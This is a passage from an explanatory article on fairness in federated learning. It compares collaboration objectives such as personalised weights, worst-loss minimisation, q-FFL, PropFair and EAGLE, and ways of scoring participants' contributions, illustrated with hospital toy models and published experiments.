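| 6 and 30 | 1.67, 1.67, 0.97 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.306 |
| 6 and 40 | 1.67, 1.73, 0.96 | 0.25, 0.251, 0.234 |

The small hospital now gains from a partner with more data, because it decides how much to rely on that partner. A hospital could always set a partner's weight to zero, so having another partner available can't raise its expected error. Donahue and Kleinberg conclude from this that no hospital would do better in a smaller group. In their later paper, they show that personalised groups always have α of at most 1 and that the 2c + 1 limit still applies.

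A simpler method is for each hospital to mix its own model with a single shared one. Donahue and Kleinberg compare this with using separate weights for every partner, in an example with three hospitals that have 30 measurements each and one that has 300. The small hospitals' error is 0.333 alone, 0.280 with one shared model, and 0.269 with separate weights. With the simpler method, the small hospitals would rather exclude the large one, since sharing only among themselves lowers their error to 0.278.

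The best weights depend on μe and σ², which the hospitals have to estimate, and three hospitals are too few to estimate σ² well. The averages 4.1, 5.0 and 4.7 vary less than those of identical hospitals usually would, so a simple estimate of σ² would be zero. But three hospitals with σ² = 1 would produce averages this close together about 13% of the time. The weights don't have to be exact, though. The weights 0.778 and 0.111 give a lower expected error than working alone for any true σ² below 2.5. If σ² is zero, their error is 0.315, which is worse than the shared average's 0.167 but still better than the 0.5 from working alone.

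### Limits of the theory

These expected errors are averages over many possible hospitals, and a real group contains particular ones. Suppose A and B have the same true average and C's is two days higher. The expected errors with 20 measurements each are then:

| Arrangement | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared average of all three | 0.611 | 1.944 |
| Personalised weights (0.778 and 0.111) | 0.364 | 0.512 |
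| A and B share, C works alone | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With the shared average, C's error is more than three times that of A and B, even though all three have equal amounts of data. Personalised weights are a good choice for a hospital that doesn't know whether it is unusual, but C does slightly worse with them than it would alone. Donahue and Kleinberg acknowledge that a participant far from the common average may have a much higher error than expected. Their model has no clusters, so it can't identify B as a better partner than C for A. A group that learned this, for example by testing every model at every hospital, could use that information.

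Using expected squared error is a choice. It penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, and large errors more than proportionally. A hospital that plans its beds around recovery times might care much more about errors in one direction.

The theory is only an analogy for neural networks, and it is sometimes too pessimistic. Unlike an average, a network takes inputs, which can indicate that a patient is older or that an image comes from a different scanner. If only the inputs differ between hospitals, one network may therefore suit them all.

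In other cases the theory is too optimistic. Combining three averages gives exactly the result of pooling the data, but combining the parameters of three networks doesn't. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* compared pooled training with federated averaging, which combines parameters, on records from three American health systems. It measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Models trained on pooled data scored 0.790, 0.802 and 0.808 at the three sites, and models from ten rounds of federated averaging scored 0.011 to 0.024 lower. Part of any loss in practice may therefore come from the training method and not from differences between the data.

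### Who gains in practice

Sharing can lower everyone's accuracy outside the toy model too. Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction*, trained a model across Amsterdam University Medical Centre and the English blood service, NHS Blood and Transplant. The model predicts from a routine blood count whether a person has low ferritin, the usual sign of iron deficiency. Ferritin was low in 2.8% of the hospital's training records and 19.5% of the blood donors'. The hospital's doctors order ferritin tests for particular patients, whereas the donor study tested everyone. Inflammation, which is more common among hospital patients, also raises ferritin, so the same ferritin cut-off doesn't mean quite the same thing at the two sites.

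Federated averaging weighted by sample size lowered the ROC-AUC at both sites compared with training alone, as in the pair with 6 and 40 measurements. FedMAP, a personalised method, raised it from 0.947 to 0.959 in Amsterdam and from 0.856 to 0.867 for the donors. FedMAP weights a site's model by how well it fits the site's own data and how close it stays to the shared model. The ranking of the methods depends somewhat on the measure. In balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and negative cases, every joint method beat local training for the donors, but none did in Amsterdam.

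With more sites, some gain and others lose. *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis* (Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues, 2025) treated five public collections of chest X-rays as separate sites. It trained a model to recognise pneumonia and X-rays with no abnormality, then tested it on each site's own images. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for the two tasks, in percent.

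| Collection | Training images | Trained alone | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children (Vietnam) | 7,728 | 76.68 | 77.37 |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 15,000 | 91.15 | 93.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 86,524 | 69.20 | 71.52 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 88,480 | 85.28 | 84.94 |
| CheXpert (US) | 128,356 | 80.99 | 79.32 |

VinDr-CXR and ChestX-ray14 clearly gained from the shared model, and CheXpert, the largest collection, clearly lost. The changes for PadChest and the children's collection could be chance. Size explains only part of this. The children's collection is the smallest and should have had the most to gain, but its patients have a median age of 2, compared with 49 to 62 in the other collections. ChestX-ray14 and PadChest are nearly the same size but had different results.

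CheXpert's whole loss was in pneumonia, where its score fell from 75.0 to 71.6. Its score for X-rays with no abnormality hardly changed. Labelling could be the reason, because CheXpert marks some findings as uncertain and the researchers counted these as negative, while the other four collections already had yes-or-no labels.

The server in this experiment gave all five sites equal weight, regardless of size. In the toy model, equal weights would give the hospitals with 6 and 40 measurements the same error, 0.979, which is much lower than the small hospital's standalone error but nearly four times the large one's. CheXpert's loss may therefore be due as much to the weights as to the data.

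Lotfinia and colleagues also started the joint training from a network pretrained on 142 million general images. The children's collection then gained significantly over training alone, and CheXpert's loss shrank to 0.7 points. But the models trained alone started from a different network, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from collaboration and how much from the better starting network.

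The three American health systems show a similar break-even point in practice. Of their 122,251 intensive-care stays, the smallest system had 22,000 and the largest about 65,800. Even so, a version of federated averaging changed the ROC-AUC by only +0.001, −0.002 and −0.008 compared with training on each system's full data. When the researchers gave the local models only a few examples, a model trained only at the other two systems generally beat the local one. Local models became competitive at around 3,000 examples, though the exact number varied with the site and the measure. A new hospital could therefore start with the shared model and move towards its own as its data accumulate.

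A joint method can improve the average result while leaving many participants worse off. Mueller and Street (2026), in *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning*, used records from 50 American hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Every hospital trained its own model, and one joint method averaged the predictions of all 50. This raised the mean balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 66.7%, but 53% of the hospitals did more than half a point worse than they did alone. Averaging predictions differs from averaging parameters, but it also treats all the sources as equally relevant to every hospital. A method that chose which models to rely on for each patient reached 73.1% and left 15% of the hospitals worse off.

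Their other experiments suggest that the kind of difference matters a great deal. When 20 participants had photographs of very different mixes of objects, averaging all predictions cut accuracy from 87.3% to 41.4% and left 98% of participants worse off. Many of the models had been trained on few or no examples of the objects that a given participant needed to recognise. When 12 participants had the same types of object in different styles, such as sketches and photographs, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 55.1%, and only 14% were worse off. This fits the distinction between differences in labels and differences in inputs, and it means a single σ² is too crude a summary for most real groups.

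Personalised training tends to spread the gains more widely. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) found that FedMAP improved results at 24 of the 25 medical centres in a trial. Centres with the weakest standalone models gained the most, with a correlation of −0.74 between standalone performance and gain. As in the toy model, personalisation brought the centres' results closer together without requiring them to use the same model, and the standard deviation of ROC-AUC across centres fell from 0.029 to 0.020.

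Participants may care about fairness as well as accuracy. Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, had 20 American states jointly train models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They selected and altered the data so that half the states had a large gap in outcomes between men and women, and the other half between married and unmarried people. They tested three joint methods for reducing such gaps against fair models that each state trained alone. Only some states benefited from joining, and for most states, a fair model trained alone reduced the gaps more. When joint training corrected for the other half's gap, a state's own gap often widened. Corbucci and colleagues recommend that participants always train a fair model of their own for comparison.

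## Aiming for equal results when the data differ

When each hospital had 20 measurements and C's true average was two days higher than the others', the shared average was much less accurate for C. The group could instead put half the weight on C's average and a quarter on each of the others. All three hospitals would then have an expected error of 1.19, and any other weights would give at least one hospital a larger error. But each hospital would have an expected error of only 0.5 using its own data, so collaborating with these weights would make all three less accurate.

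Several training methods change the weights in this way for larger models. They are designed to equalise different quantities, and the choice of quantity matters most when some participants' data are harder to predict than others'.

### Minimising the worst loss

Federated averaging minimises an average of the participants' losses. In *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019), Mohri, Sivek and Suresh instead train the model for the least favourable mixture of the participants' data:

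minimise over θ the largest value of Σ p_k · L_k(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L_k(θ) is participant k's loss, and the weights p_k can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The least favourable mixture puts all the weight on the participant with the highest loss, so the objective amounts to minimising the highest loss.

Their reason is that the model's future cases may come from a different mixture than its training data. For example, a cancer centre might supply most of the scans while most future patients go to village clinics. They show that for some mixtures, a model trained on the uniform mixture is worse than theirs by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. They call the resulting idea "good-intent fairness".

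An example with two participants and one parameter, θ, shows how this changes the model. Participant A's loss is 1 + θ², so its best model is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. Participant B's loss is 3 + (θ − 2)², so its best model is θ = 2, with a loss of 3. B's lowest possible loss, or floor, is higher because its cases are harder to predict.

The average loss is lowest at θ = 1, where A has a loss of 2 and B a loss of 4. Minimising the worst loss moves the model towards B until the two losses are equal, at 3.25 each, when θ = 1.5. This lowers B's loss by 0.75 and raises A's by 1.25.

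Minimizing the worst loss can produce a poor model even when the data are all of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues describe two participants who draw records from one distribution, in which a simple rule predicts 90% of the labels. One has four records that all break the rule, and the other has four that follow it. No model can have a training error below 50% on both sets, and a model that achieves 50% may do no better than guessing on new cases. Averaging has the same problem when each participant has four records. But if the second participant had 4,000, the four odd records would have little effect on an average weighted by size, while under the worst-loss objective they would still count as much as the 4,000.

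### Extra weight for high losses

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, wanted something less rigid that would also work for large networks of devices. They borrowed an idea from wireless networks, where operators balance total traffic against service for the worst-connected users. Their objective, q-FFL, is

minimise Σ p_k · L_k^(q+1) / (q + 1),

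where p_k is now a fixed weight, usually the participant's share of the data, and q is a number that the group chooses. During training, each participant's pull on the model is multiplied by L_k^q. If A has a loss of 2 and B a loss of 4, B's pull is twice A's at q = 1 and 32 times A's at q = 5, on top of the fixed weights. Setting q = 0 gives ordinary averaging, and a very large q gives the worst-loss objective.

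In one experiment with q-FFL, on data from a sensor network for classifying vehicles, setting q = 5 raised the accuracy of the worst tenth of devices from 43.0% to 69.9%. The accuracy of the best tenth fell from 95.7% to 94.0%, and the average hardly changed. In another experiment, each participant held pictures of one type of clothing. Averaging classified 66.0% of shirts and 84.5% of pullovers correctly. Minimising the worst loss gave 71.4% and 81.0%, and q-FFL with a large q gave 74.7% and 77.9%. Both methods did better on shirts and worse on pullovers than averaging, and q-FFL lowered the average over all the clothes from 78.8% to 77.1%.

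Later results were less favourable to q-FFL. When Zhang and colleagues split a collection of photographs among ten participants, q-FFL reached an average accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 63.6% for averaging. The worst participant's accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 53.5%. These results used q = 0.1, the best value they tried, and training with q = 5 often failed to converge.

### A bargaining objective

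Zhang and colleagues proposed PropFair, which applies Nash's bargaining solution to training. It maximises

Σ p_k · log(M − L_k),

where M is a loss level that the group chooses and M − L_k is the participant's utility. Because of the logarithm, what counts is the percentage change in each utility. The best solution is one from which no move would raise the participants' average percentage change, so a move that gives one participant 2% more and another 1% less is an improvement. A participant's pull on the model is p_k / (M − L_k), which grows quickly as its loss approaches M. If the loss gets too close to M, or passes it, the method replaces the logarithm with a straight line.

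Nash's bargaining solution measures each participant's gain relative to what it would get without a deal. PropFair measures every participant's utility relative to the same baseline, M, so a participant can have positive utility even when it does worse than it would with its standalone model.

With M = 5 and equal weights, the bargaining solution for A and B lies between averaging and the worst-loss objective:

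| Objective | θ | A's loss | B's loss | A's gap | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 1.20 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| PropFair, M = 5 | 1.25 | 2.57 | 3.56 | 1.57 | 0.56 |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | 1.38 | 2.89 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 0.39 |
| Worst loss | 1.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The choice of M also affects the result. With M = 10, θ is 1.11, and as M grows the solution approaches plain averaging.

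On the photographs, PropFair raised the worst participant's accuracy from 53.5% under averaging to 58.1%, and the average accuracy from 63.6% to 64.8%. Minimising the worst loss gave the worst participant only 56.2%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to that objective's trouble with small samples. But in predicting the next letter in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a participant, minimising the worst loss gave slightly better average and worst-participant results than PropFair.

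### Levelling down

The last two columns of the table show the loss gaps, each participant's loss minus its floor. The gaps become less equal as the losses become more equal. At θ = 1.5, A's loss is 2.25 higher than with its best model, while B's is only 0.25 higher.

Suppose that B's cases are even harder, so that its floor is 6 instead of 3. The two losses are then equal at θ = 2.25, where both are 6.06. But θ = 2 would be better for both, with a loss of 5 for A and 6 for B. Making some participants worse off for the sake of equality, without helping anyone, is called levelling down.

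Minimising the worst loss avoids this here. It stops at θ = 2, where B's loss is lowest. Rawls's difference principle would stop there too, since further equality wouldn't help the worst-off participant. Even so, moving from θ = 1 to θ = 2 raises A's loss from 2 to 5 and lowers B's only from 7 to 6.

Erraji and colleagues give a general version of the argument. If one model gives every participant exactly the same loss, that loss can't be lower than the highest floor in the group, which is that of the participant with the hardest data. In the example, A's floor is 1, but its loss can't be below 6 if the losses must be equal.

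### Equalising the gaps

Erraji and colleagues propose loss-gap parity instead. Loss parity holds to within ε if the variance of the participants' losses is at most ε. Loss-gap parity applies the same condition to their gaps, r_k(θ) = L_k(θ) − L_k*, where L_k* is participant k's floor. In the example, the gaps are equal at θ = 1 whether B's floor is 3 or 6, because the floor cancels out.

The two aims agree when all the floors are equal, since subtracting the same number from every loss doesn't change the variance. They also agree when everyone's data are similar, because any model then has similar losses for everyone and ordinary training already satisfies both.

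That remark assumes that every participant has enough data to know its floor. The hospitals with 10, 20 and 30 measurements of the same kind gained different amounts from the shared average, so their gaps would differ if measured from their standalone models. No choice of weights could make the gaps equal, because any single average has the same expected error at all three hospitals.

Their method, EAGLE, adds a penalty for unequal gaps to the average loss. With K participants, it minimises

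(1/K) · Σ_k [ L_k(θ) + λ/(K − 1) · Σ_j (r_k(θ) − r_j(θ))² ],

where j runs over the other participants and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating gives each participant's weight in training:

w_k = 1 + 4λ · (the average amount by which k's gap exceeds the others').

A participant with a larger gap than the others gets a weight above 1, and one with a smaller gap gets a weight below 1. Calculating the weights exactly would require the participants to exchange information after every training step, so EAGLE updates them only once per round:

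1. Before the joint training, each participant trains alone to estimate its floor. All weights start at 1.
2. The server sends everyone the current model, and each participant its weight.
3. Each participant calculates its gap under that model, then trains on its own records with every step multiplied by its weight.
4. It sends back its new parameters and its gap.
5. The server takes a plain average of the parameters and calculates new weights from the gaps for the next round.

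The researchers also rescale the weights to keep their overall size constant, because large swings can make training unstable.

In the example with A and B, EAGLE changes nothing, because the average loss is already lowest where the gaps are equal. It does change the result if a third participant has the same loss function as A. The average loss is then lowest at θ = 0.67, where the gap is 0.44 for A and the third participant and 1.78 for B. From there, EAGLE with λ = 0.1 sets the next weights to 0.73 for A and the third participant and 1.53 for B. Training settles at θ = 0.84, with gaps of 0.70 for the first two and 1.35 for B. A very large λ gives θ = 1, where every participant has a gap of 1.

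At λ = 0.5, the first new weights for the two similar participants would be −0.33. With a negative weight, a participant's training raises its own loss. A weight is negative whenever the participant's gap is smaller than the others' by more than 1/(4λ) on average, and the rescaling keeps the minus sign. A strong penalty can therefore equalise the gaps by making the model worse for participants who are doing well.

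### EAGLE in experiments

Erraji and colleagues first tested EAGLE on artificial data, with three participants who each had 100 points from two classes. The classes were far apart for the first participant, closer together for the second and almost completely overlapping for the third. The best dividing lines would classify about 99.8%, 76% and 56% of new points correctly, respectively. Minimising the worst loss and q-FFL both raised the first participant's loss towards the third's, much of which was unavoidable. EAGLE balanced the gaps and protected the first participant.

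They also used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, which they divided very unevenly among ten participants. The table gives the results for a neural network, averaged over four repeats. They measured gaps on records kept out of training, so a negative gap means the shared model did better than the participant's own.

| Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Variance of gaps | Accuracy |
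|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.294 | −0.512 | 0.047 | 84.4% |
| Worst loss | 0.144 | −0.497 | 0.036 | 84.3% |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 0.097 | −0.473 | 0.028 | 83.5% |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | 0.386 | −0.201 | 0.032 | 76.5% |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | 0.063 | −0.348 | 0.013 | 84.4% |
| EAGLE, λ = 5 | 0.192 | −0.268 | 0.017 | 82.8% |

EAGLE with λ = 1 had the smallest variance and the smallest loss for the worst-placed participant, without lowering average accuracy. But the largest gap is still positive, so typically at least one participant did worse than it would have alone. The participant that gained most from collaborating also gained less than it did under averaging. The evidence is weaker for a simpler linear model, where the largest gap fell from 0.106 to 0.073 but varied by more than 0.12 between repeats.

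With an even split of the same images, the linear model had a variance of 0.017 or 0.018 under every method. This fits the claim that the choice of objective hardly matters for homogeneous data. It also shows that estimated gaps can differ even when the data are of the same kind.

### Levelling down the gaps

Aiming for equal gaps can also cause levelling down. In another experiment, five participants held images of handwritten digits, and the share of ambiguous images ranged from none to all. The same model was best for everyone, but some participants gained much more than others.

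| Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Variance of gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 | 88.9% |
| EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 | 89.7% |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 | 84.3% |
| EAGLE, λ = 3 | 0.322 | 0.140 | 0.005 | 81.8% |

Every participant did better with averaging than alone. Setting λ = 3 made the gaps almost equal, but every participant then did worse than alone. Erraji and colleagues prefer λ = 0.3, which slightly improved accuracy but didn't reduce the variance.

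For example, suppose two participants have the same best model, θ = 0, and their gaps are −0.1 + θ² and −0.9 + 3θ². At θ = 0, both do better than alone, but the second gains more. The gaps are equal only where θ² = 0.4. Both gaps are then 0.3, so both participants do worse than alone. Equalizing the gaps means making the model worse for both until the second participant loses its advantage.

Erraji and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen λ levels down. They prove a bound on how much the penalty can raise the average loss. The bound grows with the square of λ and the square of how far apart the gaps can be. A group that uses EAGLE should therefore try several values of λ and reject any that leaves a participant worse off than it would be training alone, or that makes everyone worse off than a smaller λ does.

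### Poor data

Measuring a participant's result from its own best loss might seem to reward poor data. Suppose B's best loss rose from 3 to 6 because its staff labelled scans carelessly. Equal gaps would still put the model at θ = 1, so A would compromise as much as if B's staff had labelled the scans carefully.

But under equal gaps, B's carelessness raises only its own loss, from 4 to 7, and gives it no more influence over the model. Under loss parity, B would gain influence, because its higher floor moves θ from 1.5 to 2.25 and raises A's loss from 3.25 to 6.06. Equal gaps therefore protect better against poor data than loss parity does.

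This reply only partly succeeds. In the example, B's carelessness just raises B's floor, but in a real model wrong labels can also pull the parameters in the wrong direction and make the model worse for everyone. Someone who thinks careful participants deserve more than careless ones would also want B to gain less than A.

The other problem is that participants calculate their own floors. If B claimed a floor of 2 instead of 3, its gap would look larger than it is, and equalizing the reported gaps would put the model at θ = 1.25. B's loss would fall from 4 to 3.56, and A's would rise from 2 to 2.56. The server can't check B's claim because it has no access to B's records. Honest mistakes can also skew the result, because the training used to estimate a neural network's floor may stop before it finds the best model.

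A participant with few records faces the opposite unfairness. Its standalone model is poor, so it gains a lot from the shared one and has a very negative gap. EAGLE therefore gives it less weight, although it may have the greatest need. Equal gaps are most suitable when floors differ because some cases are inherently harder, and least suitable when they differ because a participant has too little data.

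### Four principles of justice as training objectives

Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, base the choice of fairness principle partly on why a participant's data are poor. Their example is a network of hospitals that train a model to classify brain tumours. They take two cases from Donahue and Kleinberg, and link the poor hospital to the egalitarian principle and the hospital that made less effort to the principle of desert. They also add two cases. If a hospital is rural and sees few patients, the others might join to help it, as Rawls's difference principle suggests. If every hospital works hard but sees different types of tumour, the network might maximise average performance, which is the utilitarian view.

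They turn each principle into an objective with the help of an estimate of how noisy a participant's data are. Each participant trains alone for a while, then measures how uncertain its model's predictions are on average. The result, v, is meant to capture unpredictability that more training wouldn't remove. It affects each participant's pull on the shared model as follows, where H is the participant's loss:

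| Principle | Pull on the model | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1/v | Accuracy on a common test set |
| Egalitarian | v | Small spread of accuracies |
| Rawlsian | v · H^β, with a large β | Change for the noisiest participant minus the average change for the others |
| Desert | b / H^(1+b), where b is the participant's share of the total of 1/v | Accuracy that falls as v rises |

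The same noise counts as a disadvantage under the Rawlsian and egalitarian objectives and as a poor contribution under the desert objective. The group can't tell from v which it is, so it has to decide before training. Carey and Wu leave out luck egalitarianism because they see no direct way to separate choices from circumstances in federated learning.

They tested the objectives with five participants on two sets of images, handwritten digits and traffic signs. The participant with the cleanest data had almost only clear images, and the one with the noisiest data had almost only ambiguous digits or signs with lens glare. The table shows their accuracy on their own kind of data, in percent.

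| Training | Digits, cleanest | Digits, noisiest | Signs, cleanest | Signs, noisiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 96.4 | 91.0 | 98.1 | 89.4 |
| Federated averaging | 96.0 | 87.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 |
| Utilitarian (β = 0.1) | 96.2 | 82.1 | 98.6 | 96.3 |
| Egalitarian | 93.7 | 90.1 | 97.6 | 97.9 |
| Worst loss | 91.3 | 91.2 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| Rawlsian (β = 5) | 90.0 | 86.6 | 75.1 | 87.5 |
| Desert | 95.6 | 64.7 | 98.3 | 46.3 |

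The egalitarian objective worked well on the traffic signs, where the noisiest participant gained 4.3 points over averaging and the cleanest lost nothing. On the digits, it narrowed the gap between them partly by lowering the cleanest participant's accuracy. But the weighting by noise may not be responsible for the more equal results, because Li and colleagues' method with q = 0, which gives no extra weight to high losses, had an equally small spread on the digits and a smaller one on the signs.

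The Rawlsian results are a clear case of levelling down. On the traffic signs, Carey and Wu's objective had the best score on their own Rawlsian measure, 8.29, but the noisiest participant's accuracy was 6.1 points lower than under averaging. The score was high only because the others lost more accuracy, about 14.4 points on average. Rawls's principle does not justify harming the worst off just because everyone else loses more. Minimising the worst loss came closer to that principle, since it raised the noisiest participant's accuracy above its level under averaging on both sets of images.

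The desert objective met its own measure, with accuracy falling almost in proportion as noise rose. But the noisiest participant's accuracy on traffic signs was 46.3%, compared with 89.4% for the model it had trained alone, so that participant would have no reason to use the shared model for its usual cases. Carey and Wu measure desert with a correlation that, like Xu and Lyu's, doesn't reflect such losses.

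Participants may still want a shared model for cases they rarely see. On a clean test set that included every participant's types of sign, the models trained alone were 46% to 72% accurate, and averaging reached 98%. A loss gap measured only on a participant's own data leaves out this benefit, so a hospital that expects its patients to change could reasonably accept a positive gap.

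## Measuring contribution when the data differ

A group that wants to reward contribution needs a score for each participant, and the score depends on the cases used to test the model. The choice of test cases hardly matters when participants have the same kind of data, because the shared model then has the same expected error on each participant's cases. When the data differ in kind, a hospital's records can improve the model a lot for some patients and not at all for others.

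### Contribution to whose cases?

Suppose A and B both hold data on a common disease, and only C holds data on a rare one. A group recognises every case of a disease if at least one member has data on it, and none otherwise. The value v(S) is the share of test cases that group S gets right. If 95% of the test cases are of the common disease and the rest are of the rare one, A alone scores 0.95, A and B together also score 0.95, C alone scores 0.05, and all three together score 1.

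A and B are interchangeable, so they split the credit for the common disease equally, and C gets all the credit for the rare one. The Shapley values, which average what each hospital adds over all joining orders, are 0.475 for A, 0.475 for B and 0.05 for C. If half the test cases are of the rare disease, the values become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. With the same training data, C's credit rises from about a tenth of A's to twice A's.

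Several test sets are defensible. A group that cares about every patient equally would use the actual patient mix, here 95% common. If C sees only the rare disease and the group gives each hospital's cases the same total weight, a third of the test is rare, and each of the three hospitals gets a third of the credit. If the group thinks missing a rare case is 19 times as bad as missing a common one, the two diseases carry equal weight in the actual mix, and C again gets half the credit.

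C's data never harm A's patients in this example, but they can when the hospitals share a single average. Take the earlier case where A and B have the same true average, C's is two days higher, and each has 20 measurements. Value is again how far the group's expected error falls below 2, the error of a guess. The Shapley values are:

| Patients used for testing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's or B's | 1.296 | 1.296 | −1.204 |
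| C's | −1.148 | −1.148 | 2.352 |
| All three hospitals' equally | 0.481 | 0.481 | −0.019 |

C's measurements are as careful as the other hospitals', but C scores slightly below zero even when every hospital's patients count equally, because A and B outnumber it. These scores assume that every hospital must use the shared average. If each hospital could choose its own weights, A could ignore C's data whenever they didn't help, and there would be no reason for C's score to be negative.

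### Five ways of scoring

The table shows five common measures for the two diseases. The values are for a case where hospitals A and B have 450 records each and C has 100. All three model updates are equally long, with A's and B's pointing in the same direction and C's perpendicular to them. The measures use different scales, so only comparisons between hospitals within each measure are meaningful.

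| Measure | A and B each, 95% common | C, 95% common | A and B each, half common | C, half common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the records | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Standalone accuracy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Similarity to the average update | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The scores in the last row are the same for both mixes because this measure uses no test cases.

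Each participant's share of the records is the easiest measure to compute, but it doesn't reflect what the records contain, so a thousand more cases of the common disease would count for more than C's whole collection.

Standalone accuracy gives A and B full credit for the same ability, so their scores add up to more than the group achieves. It also ignores what the other participants already have. Researchers still often judge other scores against it, as Xu and Lyu do. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*, using American health records to predict pancreatic cancer, with each state as a participant. The states had different numbers of patients and different kinds of patient. Three published contribution scores all correlated less strongly with the states' standalone accuracy than data size did. A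 good score should differ from standalone accuracy when participants complement each other, so a weak correlation isn't always a fault. But the gap is harder to explain that way here, because every state was predicting the same disease.

Leave-one-out scoring measures how much the group would lose if one participant left. It gives A and B a score of zero because each can replace the other, although the group would lose 95% of its correct answers if both left. The three scores add up to 0.05, while the group's value is 1. The measure can identify which single member the group could most easily do without, but it is a poor way to divide credit.

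The Shapley value splits the credit for this overlap between A and B. It takes far more computation, and its result depends on the test set.

The last measure, the cosine gradient Shapley value (CGSV), needs no test set. It compares the direction of each participant's update with that of the group's average update. Participants don't have to report anything about their data, which makes the method attractive for hospitals. However, it counts agreement with the majority as a contribution.

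### Why similarity undervalues rare data

C's similarity of 0.45 depends on how many hospitals hold common data. If ten hospitals did, each would score 0.995 and C would score 0.10. But C's records would be just as necessary, since no other hospital could recognise the rare disease.

The problem grows if the server also uses the scores as weights when it averages the updates. With three hospitals, C starts with a weight of 0.33. Its share of the similarity scores is 0.2, which becomes its next weight. This moves the average further from C's update, so C's weight falls to 0.11 and then 0.06.

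Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, tested several scores as averaging weights. Five participants trained on pictures of clothes or on photographs of objects, and some held classes that the others hardly had. The table shows the shared model's accuracy in percent.

| Weights | Clothes, all classes | Clothes, rare classes | Photographs, all classes | Photographs, rare classes |
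|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.8 | 81.8 | 64.8 | 40.0 |
| Score on a validation set (CFFL) | 84.4 | 83.0 | 62.1 | 44.7 |
| Similarity to the average (CGSV) | 50.7 | 0 | 42.1 | 0 |
| Similarity class by class (ShapFed) | 84.9 | 82.0 | 64.1 | 38.2 |
| CELM | 87.3 | 90.8 | 68.6 | 61.2 |

With CGSV, the shared model recognised no pictures from the rare classes. Equal weights, which use no score, did much better.

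CELM is Ukaye and colleagues' own method. For each participant's model and each class, the server starts with an image of random noise and changes it step by step to make the model as confident as possible that the image shows that class. A model trained on many examples of a class should reach a higher confidence. The server subtracts a baseline taken from the shared model, calculates each participant's share of the evidence for each class, and averages those shares over the classes.

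For the two diseases, this would ideally give A and B a quarter each and C a half, the same as a Shapley value with equal numbers of common and rare cases. CELM therefore treats every class as equally important, however few patients have it. The accuracies in the table also weigh all classes equally, which suits the method. They show that CELM helps to train a better model by that standard, but not that C should receive half of a payment.

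A score also has to distinguish a participant with rare data from a free-rider with little to offer. When the group contained one free-rider and no holder of rare data, CGSV gave the free-rider a lower score than a genuine participant at least 96% of the time. When a holder of rare data joined, that rate fell to 79% for the clothes and 8% for the photographs. CELM scored the free-rider lower essentially every time in both cases.

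### Rare data and the Shapley value

In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use "Mavericks" for participants who hold most of the data for some class. They argue that Shapley scores undervalue Mavericks, especially early in training, when a Maverick's update differs most from what the shared model needs. Later, a Maverick's score rises to about the level of everyone else's.

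Huang and colleagues still consider this unfair, because they expect a participant's share of the score to match its share of the data, and their Mavericks often hold more than half of the data. That standard is questionable, because if a test covers ten classes equally, a participant with half of all the records, all from one class, can account directly for only a tenth of the test cases. The low early scores are a stronger objection, because they would permanently reduce the Maverick's total in a scheme that adds up scores over all rounds.

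*Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Yang, Jarin and colleagues, 2024) calculates a separate Shapley value for each class and combines them, giving more weight to classes on which the model is less accurate. The weight of class c is proportional to exp((1 − accuracy on c) / T), where T controls how strongly the weights differ. If T = 1 and the model recognises 90% of common cases and 30% of rare-disease cases, the rare disease gets 65% of the weight. C's share is then 0.65, and A and B get about 0.18 each.

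Yang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, first with one Maverick among five participants. The Maverick's data improved the model, but its ordinary Shapley rewards were considerably lower than the other participants'. Scoring contributions class by class raised the Maverick's rewards. They then tested a group of 50 with two Mavericks, in which the server picked a tenth of the participants for each round. Under three other selection methods, the model was about as accurate without the Mavericks as with them, whereas the new method made use of their data. They leave open how to stop someone from pretending to be a Maverick.

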